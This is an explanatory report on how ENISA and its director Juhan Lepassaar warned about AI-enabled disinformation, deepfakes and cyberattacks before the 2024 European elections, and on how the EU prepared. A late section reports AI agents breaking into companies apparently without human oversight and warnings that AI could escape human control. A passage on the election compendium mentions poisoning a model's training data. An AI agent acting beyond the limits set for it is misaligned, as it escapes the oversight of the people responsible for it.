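# Juhan Lepassaar's warnings on AI, deepfakes and disinformation before the 2024 European elections

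## What Lepassaar and ENISA said before the elections

Juhan Lepassaar is an Estonian official who heads the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, known as ENISA. Between October 2023 and May 2024, he and the agency warned several times that cyberattacks and information manipulation, including manipulation aided by artificial intelligence (AI), threatened the European Parliament elections of 6 to 9 June 2024. Voters in all 27 member states choose the Parliament, and the result also shapes the European Commission, the EU's executive. Some press coverage did not distinguish between Lepassaar and the agency, but their statements on AI differed. ENISA mentioned AI in a headline in October 2023. Lepassaar's quotations in the agency's election announcements did not mention it, but he called it a big threat in an interview nine days before voting began.

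### The office, the agency and the terms

Lepassaar took office on 16 October 2019. According to ENISA's *The Executive Director*, he spent the previous six years at the Commission, where he ran the private office of Vice-President Andrus Ansip and led the preparation and negotiation of the EU Cybersecurity Act. The Act made ENISA, founded in 2004, a permanent agency with a wider mandate. The agency's management board has since voted to give him a second five-year term, which began in October 2024.

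ENISA's stated mission is to achieve a high common level of cybersecurity across the Union. It publishes threat reports and guidelines, organises exercises and works on certification schemes, but it does not run or police elections. When it announced an election exercise in November 2023, it noted that member states have the main responsibility for protecting the integrity of the elections. Lepassaar's warnings are therefore advice, and national authorities decide how to respond.

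ENISA uses "information manipulation" to mean intentional, coordinated and deceptive behaviour in the information space, whether or not the content is false. For example, a network of fake accounts that promotes an accurate news story at an agreed time would count. "Disinformation" means false or misleading content spread to deceive, or to gain money or political advantage. EU officials call manipulation by foreign states, other foreign actors or their proxies "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI). According to ENISA's *Foreign Information Manipulation Interference (FIMI) and Cybersecurity* (2022), the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, proposed that term.

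A deepfake is a realistic image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. A cheap fake, or shallow fake, uses simple editing or real footage in a false context and needs no AI. In a DDoS (distributed denial of service) attack, the attacker floods a website with traffic from many machines until nobody else can reach it. This involves no deceptive content.

### Why worry was high in autumn 2023

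Chatbots had come into mass use within the previous year, and Lepassaar had already commented on them. In a statement that ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* dates to 27 April 2023, he said that consumers and businesses were using advanced chatbot platforms, and that the questions AI raised came down to "our capacity to assess its impact, to monitor and control it". The occasion was ENISA's report on technical standards, *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*. At a conference on AI cybersecurity that June, he argued that "we need to scrutinise how these systems work" to secure them and protect privacy, according to ENISA's *Is Secure and Trusted AI Possible?*. He discussed chatbots and AI as products that need securing, and did not mention elections in either quotation.

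Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the main pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with a prominent journalist. Both quickly denied it was genuine. The clip went viral during the country's "silence period", when the media may not discuss election developments. Šimečka had led in the polls but lost to Robert Fico, who had campaigned on ending military support for Ukraine. Commentators began to ask whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time.

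A deepfake probably did not decide Slovakia's 2023 election, or at least not by itself. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) call that explanation reductive in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. They point out that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the exit polls that showed Šimečka ahead likely understated Fico's support. Websites and social media profiles had pushed pro-Kremlin narratives in Slovakia since at least 2010. Before the vote, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed disinformation narratives about election manipulation.

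The last of those figures can support either side of the argument, since De Nadal and Jančárik acknowledge that a public that already suspects fraud is a good audience for a fake recording about fraud. They also do not dismiss the clip, which appears to have circulated widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels. Researchers find it hard to estimate the reach of material once it moves to encrypted applications. Fico kept silent about the recording, but other prominent politicians shared it. Their commentary does not measure how many people heard the clip or changed their vote because of it. The case is decent evidence that someone can release a plausible fake when the media can hardly respond, but weak evidence that doing so decides elections.

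### The press release of 19 October 2023

Less than three weeks after the Slovak vote, ENISA published its annual threat report with a press release titled *EU Elections at Risk with Rise of AI-Enabled Information Manipulation*. The release is the agency's strongest public statement on AI before the elections, mostly because of its title. An introductory line says the report highlights the disruptive impact of AI chatbots and AI-enabled manipulation of information. The agency also called for vigilance ahead of 2024.

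ENISA was more cautious further down in the release. It described manipulation campaigns as a major threat to election processes, but didn't mention AI in that sentence. It discussed deepfakes separately, saying they can help with "realistic and targeted social engineering attacks", which trick people into actions such as handing over a password or opening a malicious file. It then warned of the "potential misuse" of chatbots by criminals and others for phishing (fraudulent messages), information manipulation and cybercrime. The release contains no example of anyone using AI against an election. ENISA added that several older techniques take much less effort, still work very well and were on the rise again. One of them is malvertising, the use of online advertisements to deliver malicious software.

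The release also warns about supply chain attacks, in which an intruder reaches a target through compromised software or services from one of its suppliers. ENISA called their impact "a substantial concern in relation to the upcoming elections" because they had hit public administrations and digital service providers. The release's headline does not mention these attacks.

Lepassaar contributed two sentences. He said that trust in the electoral process would depend on secure infrastructure and on "the integrity and availability of information", and that it was now up to "us" to take the necessary actions. He did not mention AI, deepfakes or chatbots. His reference to the "integrity" of information could fairly be read as including disinformation. But integrity and availability are also standard terms in computer security, where they mean that nobody has tampered with data and that users can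 access it when they need it, so the remark could apply equally to a server holding election results or to public debate. The quotation alone does not settle which he meant.

Journalists tended to link Lepassaar's quotation to AI. Mangin's *ENISA warns of growing role that artificial intelligence could play in elections* placed it directly after a sentence on the influence AI could have on election campaigns. Infosecurity Magazine's *ENISA Warns of Rising AI Manipulation Ahead of Upcoming European Elections* opened with AI as a key threat and introduced the same words as Lepassaar's warning about the growing cyber threat to democracies, though it also mentioned the agency's remark about older techniques. Neither outlet misquoted him, but the placement gives the impression that Lepassaar himself spoke about AI that day, when the comments on AI came from the agency.

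### The exercise and the compendium

A month later, on 21 November 2023, the European Parliament hosted an exercise to rehearse the response to cyber incidents at the elections, which its services had organised with the Commission and ENISA. ENISA's announcement, *EU cybersecurity exercise*, includes statements from five officials, none of which mentions AI. Dita Charanzová, a vice-president of the Parliament, spoke of "disinformation and information manipulation", and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, called cyberattacks and disinformation a threat to democracies.

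Lepassaar kept closer to his agency's work. He spoke of a shared responsibility for "the security and reliability of the digital tools used to process the information", and promised support for national election authorities in case of a cyber incident. The November announcement was also noticeably less alarming than the October one. It said that "all is in place" for Europeans to trust the electoral process, whereas the earlier announcement had described the elections as "at risk". The two are compatible, since an agency may see a danger and also believe that the authorities are ready for it.

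AI came up again in March 2024, when the NIS Cooperation Group, in which member states, the Commission and ENISA coordinate cybersecurity policy, updated its 2018 election guidance. The compendium (NIS Cooperation Group, 2024) is for the national bodies that manage and secure elections. In its announcement, *Safeguarding EU elections amidst cybersecurity challenges*, ENISA listed what had changed since the 2019 European elections: rapid developments in AI "including deep fakes", hackers for hire who pose as activists, more sophisticated attackers and the geopolitical situation. It called the coverage of hybrid threats, including foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), disinformation on social media, AI and deepfakes, a core addition.

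Here the agency explicitly connected deepfakes to elections, which it had not quite done in the body of the October release. Lepassaar did not make that connection in his quotation. It repeats the October one almost word for word, with "reliability" of the electoral processes in place of "trust" in them. He then asks for an assessment of "the new challenges", better preparation and the protection of democracies. AI may well have been among the challenges he meant, but only the surrounding text names them.

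### The Associated Press interview of 28 May 2024

The interview is the best evidence for Lepassaar's own view because he was answering a reporter's questions, not supplying a quote for an announcement. He spoke to Derek Gatopoulos of the Associated Press at ENISA's headquarters in Athens on the evening of 28 May. He called "AI-enabled disinformation and information manipulation" a big threat and said this was emphasised "also by member states' cybersecurity agencies". The phrase "hyperrealistic video and audio clips known as deepfakes" appears in the sentence before that remark in *Hacktivist attacks on Europe have doubled since 2023* (Gatopoulos, 2024), but it is the reporter's, and he attributes the point to unnamed experts.

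Lepassaar's wording is roundabout. "Also" implies that others besides the national agencies had stressed the threat, and the natural reading is that he counted himself and ENISA among them. Euronews' *Disruptive attacks double in EU in recent months, cybersecurity chief says* (2025) shortened the remark so that only the national agencies hold the view and he just reports it. The fuller quotation supports the somewhat stronger claim that he endorsed the assessment himself while crediting others with it too. He did not describe a particular AI-made fake or estimate how much such material was circulating.

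The Euronews copy is dated 29 May 2025, which is a year too late. It describes "the June European elections" as upcoming, and the Independent published the same interview on 29 May 2024 as *Europe's cybersecurity chief says disruptive attacks have doubled recently* (Gatopoulos, 2024).

Most of the conversation was about attacks on computer systems. Lepassaar said the number of attacks by hacktivists (attackers who claim a political cause, sometimes as cover for a state) had doubled in Europe between the last quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2024, which he called "quite a significant" increase. He said these attackers mainly aim to cause disruption. Gatopoulos, citing Lepassaar, adds that investigators had traced many of the disruptive attacks to Russia-backed groups and that the attackers were also targeting election-related services. The article does not identify those services or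 give the number of attacks, so the scale of the problem is hard to judge.

But Lepassaar said the methods were mostly unsuccessful and that attackers often tried them out in Ukraine before turning to EU countries. He called the attacks "part of the Russian war of aggression", which he said Russia waged physically in Ukraine and also digitally in the rest of Europe. Nothing he said about AI in the interview was as specific as this account of the attacks, which identified a trend, a culprit and a pattern of spread. He also compared digital security to road safety, saying he wanted people to be as alert in "any kind of a digital environment" as drivers are on the road.

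### His remarks on AI in October 2026

Lepassaar later spoke about AI at more length in an interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, which Daily Baltic's *EU cybersecurity chief says AI exploits freedom humans give it* (2026) summarised on 1 October. He discussed AI agents, which are programs that use a language model in repeated cycles to plan, analyse and adjust their actions until they reach a goal. In the preceding months, there had been reports of such systems breaking into companies, apparently without human oversight, and researchers and executives had just warned at the United Nations that AI could escape human control.

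Lepassaar rejected that description. He argued that agents are not conscious and do not act independently, because people set their objectives and limits. In his view, problems arise when people give agents too much freedom, overlook what they can do or make design mistakes, and the loopholes agents exploit are instructions that someone left too flexible. He took a similar position in April 2023, when he said the questions about AI came down to whether people can assess, monitor and control it. But he also said that models trained on large collections of open-source code are very effective at finding weaknesses in software and fairly good at exploiting them. He added that criminals increasingly use them for this, while fixing the weaknesses often takes more time and human work.

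## What ENISA's 2023 threat report found about AI and information manipulation

ENISA (2023) counted about 2,580 incidents between July 2022 and June 2023, plus 220 aimed at two or more member states, in the threat report behind its October press release. Its analysts listed information manipulation as one of eight main threats and discussed AI in the chapter on it. They could not tell from their cases whether anyone was yet misusing AI on a very large scale, and most of the fake material they saw looked like cheap fakes. Neither point appeared in the press release.

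### How the agency counted

ENISA staff listed major incidents as they appeared in open sources. They worked with outside experts to search news articles, intelligence reports and security research for trends, and added the agency's own threat intelligence. The count therefore mostly covers incidents that somebody chose to publish information about. The agency warned that reported attacks can rise even if actual attacks don't, because media attention shifts and attackers sometimes claim victims on Telegram without doing any real damage. It also expected its numbers to grow as it got better at finding incidents.

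DDoS attacks and ransomware made up nearly half of the observed events. Information manipulation ranked lower, behind social engineering and threats to data. Of the manipulation events, 47% targeted individuals, 29% public administration, 9% defence and 8% media and entertainment.

ENISA's label "individuals" mostly means the general public. It covers events aimed at civil society rather than at a particular sector. The percentages are shares of events, so they don't measure how many people a campaign reached or whether it persuaded anyone. ENISA tried to assess the effects of each incident, but found psychological and reputational harm particularly hard to assess, partly because open sources alone could not reveal it.

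### Is information manipulation a cybersecurity threat?

ENISA had tracked "disinformation" and "misinformation" since 2021. In the 2023 edition it switched to "information manipulation" because that term describes behaviour and so fits better with the other threats on the list, which are hostile acts such as breaking into a network.

Security specialists usually try to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. ENISA argued that manipulation directly attacks integrity, and that leaking hacked documents also damages confidentiality. It added that manipulators often combine manipulation with other attacks, such as DDoS, and exploit weak checks on who is speaking online. False information can also mislead people responding to a crisis.

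ENISA acknowledged that the link between cybersecurity and information manipulation is often debated. It said that good security practice can make the information environment sounder but could not solve the problem alone. It defines foreign information manipulation as mostly legal behaviour, so police and security teams often have no offence to pursue.

The integrity argument is the weaker part of the case. If a campaigner posts a false story from their own account, nobody has tampered with data, so a security team has nothing to restore. The argument holds only if public debate as a whole can have integrity, the broader of the two readings that Lepassaar's October quotation allows.

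The argument from combined attacks has better support. After explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, a conspiracy theory blamed Britain, citing a text message that British officials had supposedly sent to American officials. Reports that someone had hacked British officials' phones made the message seem more credible, but ENISA pointed out that the alleged hack would have come to light before the explosions, so it could not have been the source of the message. The manipulators exploited reports of a cyberattack, and someone who knew the details of the attack could help rebut their story.

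Hacktivists carried out the great majority of the manipulation incidents that involved a real or claimed DDoS attack. ENISA cited research estimating that about 40% of attacks by NoName057, a pro-Russian group, succeeded, and that a fifth of the successes it claimed may not have been its own work. But a group that wants attention can get it just by claiming an attack, because the public tends to react to apparent effects and few people can check whether a website really went down or who was responsible.

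### Where the manipulation cases came from

The strategic communications division of the European External Action Service supplied the data on most of the events in the chapter on manipulation. The analysts kept events that matched cybersecurity keywords such as "phishing" and "defacement", which means vandalising a website. Most of these had known or suspected links to Russia's war against Ukraine. ENISA stressed that this was a likely origin, not a formal attribution, and that a source's presence in the data did not prove that it worked for the Russian government or meant to deceive.

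The diplomatic service's division concentrates on foreign manipulation by particular strategic actors, so a hoax by a domestic party or a website seeking advertising revenue would probably not appear in the data. The keyword filter favours cases with a technical element, so the data cannot show how often manipulation accompanies a cyberattack. The filter would also tend to miss a fake recording posted from an ordinary account, such as the Šimečka clip in Slovakia.

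ENISA accepted that its data collection might explain Russia's prominence. It still thought it "highly likely" that the focus on the war reflected a real trend, because manipulation has long been part of Russian security strategy and because the number of analysed events had grown significantly since its 2022 report with the EU's diplomatic service. The second reason is much weaker, because ENISA had itself warned that more recorded incidents do not necessarily mean more activity, and the chapter's prose does not state how many manipulation incidents it had analysed.

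The analysts then coded each incident with two catalogues of attacker behaviour. DISARM (Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management) covers information manipulation, and MITRE ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems. Both divide an operation into tactics (the attacker's intermediate goals) and techniques (the ways of reaching them).

| Catalogue | Most frequent tactics, in order | What the attacker does | Main techniques ENISA found |
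|---|---|---|---|
| DISARM | Develop Content | Makes or acquires text, images and other material | Video and text, almost half of the techniques |
| DISARM | Maximise Exposure | Spreads material as widely as possible | Cross-posting, then amplifying existing stories |
| DISARM | Develop Narratives | Promotes a storyline over time | Reacting to breaking news or a crisis |
| ATT&CK | Resource Development | Creates, buys or steals what an operation needs | Opening accounts and acquiring infrastructure |
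| ATT&CK | Impact | Manipulates, interrupts or destroys systems and data | Data manipulation |
| ATT&CK | Defence Evasion | Avoids detection | Masquerading |

If someone copies a newspaper's website to publish an invented story, registering the web address counts as Resource Development in ATT&CK, and posing as the newspaper counts as masquerading. Writing the story is Develop Content in DISARM, and having fake accounts share it is Maximise Exposure. One incident can therefore add to several rows, and the agency's charts show shares of tactics and techniques, not of incidents.

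Using both catalogues gives security teams and disinformation researchers a common way to describe the same operation, but some ATT&CK terms don't fit information manipulation exactly. In ATT&CK, masquerading usually means disguising a file or program, and ENISA said it had broadened the definition to include hiding who was behind a piece of content. It also applied "data manipulation" to real material presented misleadingly. The finding that data manipulation made up more than 20% of all ATT&CK techniques is therefore not evidence that attackers were altering databases.

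### The RRN campaign

The chapter's most detailed case is RRN, a campaign given that name by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. Other researchers call it Doppelganger, and it was still active in 2024. Between June 2022 and May 2023, VIGINUM observed the registration of 355 domain names that imitated media outlets in France and nine other countries in Europe, the Americas and the Middle East. The operators used typosquatting, registering addresses so close to real ones that readers may not notice the difference.

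Networks of fake social media accounts, including automated ones, spread the links. The operators also paid for sponsored posts that only a chosen group of users could see. They could use geofencing to send visitors to different pages depending on their location. The links also passed through several other addresses before reaching the final site.

According to ENISA, these methods helped the operators reach their intended audience, get around the platforms' moderation rules and stop outsiders from mapping the network. A moderator who checks only the first address in a chain may find nothing wrong, and an investigator in another country may see a different page from the one the target sees. The summary of the case does not mention AI. A reader who trusts a familiar newspaper's name and design may believe a false article whether a person or an AI wrote it.

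RRN is also the best example of how a cybersecurity agency might help. Security teams already look for imitation domains because criminals use them to steal passwords, and they know how to trace redirects. They can do this without deciding whether each article is true.

### What the analysts said about AI

The title of the section on AI, "'Cheap fakes' and AI-enabled manipulation of information", puts cheap fakes first, which fits its findings. ENISA had also raised AI-enabled manipulation in its 2021 and 2022 reports, but since then easy-to-use tools had arrived that could produce very realistic images or authoritative-sounding text from a short instruction.

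The agency organised the possible effects using a diagram adapted from Goldstein and colleagues' *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which separates the actors behind a campaign, their behaviour and the content they spread. According to the agency, cheap, easy tools could let more people run campaigns, and it cites an article about an AI disinformation machine that cost $400 to build. Automation could change behaviour by letting a campaign produce far more material or hold individual conversations with its targets, and the content itself could become more convincing.

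ENISA cited the view of some experts that false AI-made content might not be the main problem, because people had learned to be suspicious of edited photographs and could adapt again. It was more concerned about the speed, volume and scale of production. It also worried more about tailoring, where a campaign gives different people different messages, and interactive disinformation, where a system answers a person's objections one at a time. Outsiders have more trouble noticing and correcting false claims that only one person sees.

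These were forecasts. For the claims about tailored and interactive disinformation, the agency cited press coverage of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's testimony to the US Congress and a Guardian article on the risk to elections in Britain and the United States. Neither source documented a campaign that had used the technique. The Guardian citation is the closest the section on AI comes to discussing elections.

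The report's one example of a large effect came from May 2023, when a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on Twitter and affected the stock market. ENISA took this as evidence of the power of a deepfake on a large scale, though it did not say how far prices moved. The case does show that a single false image can have consequences before people correct it. But the press report ENISA cites is about verified accounts spreading the story, so the apparent reliability of the accounts may have mattered as much as the quality of the picture. Traders also react within minutes, while voters usually have longer to hear a correction, unless the fake appears just before they vote.

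ENISA was much more guarded about its own cases. Several apparent deepfake videos had emerged during the war in Ukraine, but the incidents did not contain enough information to "assess conclusively" whether AI misuse "on an exponential scale" had materialised. Fake accounts and bots remained common, and the supposedly leaked documents and images seemed to be mostly cheap fakes. The agency could not rule out that AI had played some part, and noted that websites were already publishing AI-generated news with little or no human oversight.

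The finding does not show whether AI misuse was rare, though it gives some evidence that older methods remained in wide use. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the data cover only about seven months in which the public could use it. An analyst often cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote a short post, and incident reports may not record how someone made an image. The keyword filter also made the cases a poor sample for estimating how common AI misuse was.

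The agency thought that AI tools might also help detect AI-made material, possibly leading to an arms race, but it did not predict which side would win. It used stronger language in its chapter on threats to data, where it called chatbots potentially powerful weapons for spreading manipulated information and deepfakes and described detecting AI content as urgent. The incidents in that passage were of a different kind, including a data breach at ChatGPT that may have exposed some users' payment information.

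### Chatbots and cloned voices in fraud

The evidence on AI was more concrete in the chapter on social engineering. ENISA identified three uses of AI for criminals: writing more convincing phishing messages, cloning voices, and searching data for promising targets. The security company Check Point had shown that ChatGPT could write phishing emails, including messages aimed at a particular person with a malicious file attached, but this did not show how often criminals used it that way.

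Darktrace, another security company, observed a 135% increase in "novel social engineering attacks" from January to February 2023, as ChatGPT spread. The messages had more text, more punctuation and longer sentences. The agency thought this suggested generative AI was helping attackers work quickly and at scale. The timing is consistent with this, but the figure covers only one month-to-month change and does not prove that a chatbot wrote the messages.

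Criminals had already used cloned voices to steal money. They can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio taken from social media, and the US Federal Trade Commission had warned about callers who posed as relatives in trouble. In 2019, fraudsters imitated a chief executive's voice and persuaded the head of a British company to transfer $243,000. ENISA called that case very rare for its time but expected a spike in similar attacks. The FBI had also seen people use live deepfake video in job interviews to gain access to company data, mostly without success because the tools were not yet good enough.

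A caller could plausibly use a cloned voice against an election campaign, for example by imitating a candidate to get a password from an assistant. The fraud cases show that cloned voices can fool one person for a few minutes, but they are much weaker evidence of what cloned voices would do to an election result, because changing a result requires reaching many voters and withstanding public denials.

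### Did the headline match the report?

In the headline of its October release, ENISA called the elections "at risk" and announced a "rise" in AI-enabled manipulation, but its analysis establishes neither claim. ENISA had recorded more manipulation incidents than before, but it did not count AI-enabled ones separately, so it had not measured a rise in them. The release also left out cheap fakes, which come first in the title of the report's section on AI.

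The report's executive summary, overview and chapters on threat actors, social engineering, data and information manipulation do not mention the 2024 European elections. The press release added that link, for both manipulation campaigns and supply chain attacks. The overview gives the same figures as the press release for supply chain attacks, with 21% affecting public administration and 16% involving digital service providers, but does not relate them to a vote.

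The chapter on manipulation does discuss elections in general. It describes a journalistic investigation into a team of Israeli contractors who claimed to have manipulated more than 30 elections through hacking and automated disinformation. The team apparently had software that controlled more than 30,000 fake social media profiles. This is more direct evidence of a threat to elections than anything in the section on AI, although it depends partly on the claims of people selling a service.

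The release's paragraph on deepfakes and AI closely follows a passage on cybercrime in the report's chapter on threat actors. In that passage, the warning about chatbots comes from Europol, the EU's police agency, and the analysts add that AI suits highly targeted but expensive campaigns. ENISA repeated the warning in the release as its own but left out the remark about cost and the inconclusive finding from the chapter on manipulation.

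The law firm Akin published a summary, *EU Cybersecurity Agency Warns of Increased Cyber Risk Due to Generative AI* (2023), on the same day as the report. It lists the use of voice cloning to spread misinformation during elections among the report's largest threats, but the report's chapter on social engineering discusses cloned voices only in scams and fraud.

There is a good case for warning before the evidence is conclusive, because election authorities need months to prepare and a threat report based on completed incidents will always lag behind a new technology. The Slovak recording gave the agency a new reason to worry, but it appeared after the data ended in June and before the report's release in October, so the statistics could not reflect it. Much of the preparation would also help against older methods. For example, authorities need to be able to correct a false clip quickly whether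 it was made with an AI tool or ordinary editing.

The word "rise" in the release implies that AI-enabled manipulation had already increased, which the analysts had not been able to confirm. The emphasis on AI could also lead officials to prepare for the wrong threat. Software that detects synthetic images will not flag a genuine photograph with a false caption or find 355 imitation domains. Alarm could also do harm if it encourages voters to dismiss real recordings or suspect fraud without evidence, though nobody has shown that this release had that effect.

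The criticism therefore applies more to the headline than to the decision to issue a warning or the release's more cautious text. ENISA could have kept the call for vigilance and added one sentence saying that its analysts had mostly seen cheap fakes and did not yet know how widely manipulators were using AI.

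## How the EU and its member states rehearsed and prepared

On 21 November 2023, less than five weeks after ENISA's October press release, national officials met at the European Parliament for EU ELEx23, an exercise in responding to attacks on the coming elections. They mostly practised protecting election technology and keeping the public informed if something went wrong. The exercise also touched on disinformation, but the Commission and other bodies were mainly responsible for getting platforms and parties to deal with deceptive content.

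### How the exercise worked

National electoral and cybersecurity authorities sent the players. The three organisers (the Parliament, the Commission and ENISA) sent observers, as did CERT-EU, which handles cyber incidents at EU institutions. The Commission paid for the exercise through a fund that mainly supports exchanges between national election experts, according to the Commission's *Report on the 2024 elections to the European Parliament* (2025).

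In a tabletop exercise like this one, the organisers describe a crisis in stages, without attacking any real computers. After each stage, the players decide what they would do, whom they would tell and what they would say in public. A team might discover that its plan names an official who has left, or that nobody has a night-time number for the company hosting the results website.

The NIS Cooperation Group's *Compendium on Elections Cybersecurity and Resilience* (2024) gives a Czech example. Before the 2017 parliamentary election, the national cyber agency trained the statistical office with a presentation and discussion about attacks abroad. A DDoS attack then disabled the official results website. For the presidential election in January 2018, the agency ran a tabletop exercise instead, brought in the office's suppliers and put the players under time pressure. The exercise focused on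 public communication and on weaknesses that the office could fix quickly.

ENISA listed five aims for EU ELEx23:

- learn more about the critical parts of European elections, including how aware parties, campaign organisations and IT suppliers were of the risks;
- improve cooperation between the relevant national authorities, and with EU bodies;
- check that member states could assess risks, quickly work out what was happening in an incident and coordinate what they told the public;
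- test crisis plans and procedures for cyberattacks and hybrid threats, including disinformation campaigns;
- find any other gaps, and ways to close them before the elections.

### What had changed since 2019

ENISA did not describe the 2023 scenarios in its announcement, so the best guide to them is the first edition of the exercise, EU ELEx19. ENISA's *EUELEX 19 After Action Report* (2019) gives the full script. On 5 April 2019, 80 players from 27 member states worked through a fictional campaign by a single well-resourced attacker. It began with reports of back doors in network equipment from an invented manufacturer, GearX. Centrally managed trolls then used the resulting fears about privacy to stir up street protests.

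Eight incidents followed. In one, election officials received an email with a fake security checklist, supposedly based on the real 2018 edition of the compendium. Opening the attachment gave the attacker administrator passwords for the national voter register. Checks later found more than 20,000 illegitimate or duplicate entries in registers across the EU, and the teams had to say whether they would postpone the elections. Two hours after the polls opened, a DDoS attack caused outages at government and media websites while hijacked pages showed false results.

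The players' most useful disagreement was over whether to tell EU authorities about the stolen passwords. Fourteen national teams would have told them everything, while ten would have kept the incident within their own borders until they had assessed its full impact. Three gave other answers. In a real attack, that delay could have let the same email work in a neighbouring country. One team objected that nobody could obtain administrator passwords for its register this way, which may have been true, but exercises are meant to challenge such assumptions.

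The EU's exercises covered disinformation before 2023. *EU Member States test their cybersecurity preparedness*, ENISA's announcement of the 2019 exercise, listed disinformation campaigns among the threats and included the authorities that deal with them. In the 2019 script, social media groups also falsely claimed that governments were using a hacked tool to pass on voters' data. Neither the 2019 nor the 2023 list of aims mentions AI.

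The clearest addition in 2023 was cooperation with the Commission officials who enforce the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose, including risks to elections. This made sense because some member states had complained in 2019 that they had no formal procedure for contacting social media platforms or could not reach them directly. The DSA became fully applicable only in February 2024, so participants were practising with a system that was still being built.

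EU ELEx23 also left more time to act on what it revealed, because it took place more than six months before the 2024 vote. The 2019 exercise was held less than two months before that year's vote, and some participants said that such work should have started earlier.

### Blue OLEx and the wider crisis network

A separate exercise in the second half of 2023, Blue OLEx 2023, tested what would happen in a much larger emergency. It was a two-day tabletop exercise in The Hague, according to Industrial Cyber's *EU, ENISA, member states join forces on Blue OLEx ’23 tabletop exercises*. Senior executives from the 27 national authorities in charge of cyber crises or cyber policy took part, along with the Commission and ENISA.

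Participants in the Blue OLEx 2023 exercise tested EU-CyCLONe, the network through which national crisis authorities coordinate during large-scale cyber incidents. EU law defines these as incidents that exceed one member state's capacity to respond or significantly affect at least two. ENISA's *BLUE OLEX 2023* cites the coming elections as one reason to strengthen the EU's capacities, but the exercise dealt with managing any major cyber crisis and working with political leaders during it. An attack on electricity companies in several countries would call for the same network. The exercise would have mattered for the elections mainly if an attack on them had become too big for the affected country to handle alone.

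### What the 2024 compendium added

The first edition of the compendium, from 2018, covered the cybersecurity of election technology. Most EU voters still use pen and paper, but the systems around the vote are digital. Before EU ELEx23, ENISA surveyed 41 organisations in 22 countries and found that they used digital technology mostly for voter registers and for sending and displaying results. The NIS Cooperation Group lists threats to these systems at each stage of an election:

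| Stage | Possible target | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Registration of parties, candidates and voters | Overloading a system so that a party misses the deadline |
| Campaign | Candidates' devices, accounts and websites | Hacking a candidate's email or leaking confidential information |
| Voting and counting | Systems that count votes or transmit results | Tampering with the links that carry interim results |
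| Public communication | Media systems and results websites | Defacing a page or making it unreachable |
| All stages | Government servers and websites | Posting misinformation about the election on a hacked official site |

The compendium also treats the period after the vote, when officials audit the process, as a separate stage, but lists no threats specific to it. Misinformation appears by name only once in this list, as something an intruder could post on an official website.

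False claims on social media instead come under the 2024 edition's chapter on hybrid threats, alongside FIMI and AI. According to a footnote, the EU's diplomatic service alone contributed the material for this chapter, and hybrid threats, "especially disinformation and social media platforms", are outside the cybersecurity group's mandate. The group therefore had no mandate to act on the part of the compendium closest to Lepassaar's later warning about AI-enabled disinformation.

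The compendium's section on AI lists weaknesses in AI systems that election authorities or campaigns might use. Attackers could poison training data so that the model learns to behave as they want. A poisoned model used to check registrations might wrongly flag genuine voters from one district. Biased training data could also produce unfair results without an attack. The compendium gives no example of either problem in an election. Its warning about AI-aided social engineering is better supported, because ENISA's 2023 threat report had already documented the practice.

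As examples of synthetic media, the compendium cites the fake Šimečka recording in Slovakia and the wide use of AI-generated content by presidential candidates in Argentina. It warns that unlabelled AI material can cause confusion even if it is not fake. It also lists benefits of AI, such as detecting cyberattacks, translating information and answering voters' questions.

The same chapter includes a Polish case study labelled "deepfake". Two days before the 2023 parliamentary election, Polish media published a video of police responding to a bomb threat at a polling station. Pro-Russian accounts then shared it with the false claim that explosions had already occurred. As described, the footage was real and only the context was false, which makes it a cheap fake rather than a deepfake. A quick statement from the police or the election authority might have helped.

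The compendium's practical advice is mostly about organisation and computer security. It recommends a national election network with a single point of contact, agreed steps for escalating a crisis and backup ways to communicate, such as lists of phone numbers. It advises authorities to test whether their systems can cope with election-night traffic, which also gives some indication of how well they would withstand a DDoS attack. It also advises them to approach parties and candidates, who may not ask the government for security advice. The suggested topics for awareness campaigns include phishing, passwords, software updates and ransomware, but not deepfakes.

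ENISA also produced a checklist to make the bodies that support elections more aware of the risks, and sent biweekly threat briefs to what it called relevant stakeholders. ENISA did not describe the briefs' contents in its announcement, so it is unclear how much they covered AI.

### Where ENISA's part ended

Other institutions led the work on deceptive content. In spring 2024, the European Commission issued DSA guidelines whose recommendations included labelling and watermarking AI-generated material. It then ran a stress test in which platforms, national regulators and civil society groups practised responding to information manipulation.

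On 8 April 2024, all the European political parties signed a code of conduct, promising to avoid misleading content and clearly label anything made with AI. Only some national parties signed, although national parties run most of the campaigning that voters see.

On 24 April, Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the EU, activated the Union's crisis response arrangements to deal with foreign interference. It used the information-sharing mode, which helped member states and EU institutions exchange what they knew.

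### Did the preparation work?

No evaluation of EU ELEx23 appears to have been published. ENISA released its report on the 2019 exercise on 12 May that year, before the vote, and ENISA (2024) published one on Cyber Europe 2024, a general cyber exercise. The public record of EU ELEx23 is mostly announcements. Agence Europe's *European Parliament, European Commission, and ENISA conduct joint exercise* (2023) reported the aims on the day but not how participants performed. National election officials discussed feedback from the exercise that December. It is most likely to be found in the minutes of their 6 December meeting, which the Commission lists on its page *European Cooperation Network on Elections*.

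Without the results, outsiders cannot tell whether the teams still disagreed about sharing information, as they had in 2019, or whether they fixed the gaps they found. The Commission counts the updated compendium as a follow-up to the exercise, so the exercise did contribute to written guidance. But the compendium's entry on EU ELEx23 describes the aims and participants without mentioning any weaknesses they found.

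The European Commission later asked member states what they had done. Of the 25 that replied, 24 said they had ensured effective testing and auditing, and 20 said they had trained election officials. Parties were less well prepared, with about half of the national parties in a separate survey reporting any cybersecurity measures. These figures are self-reported and do not show whether the measures worked or whether the exercise prompted them.

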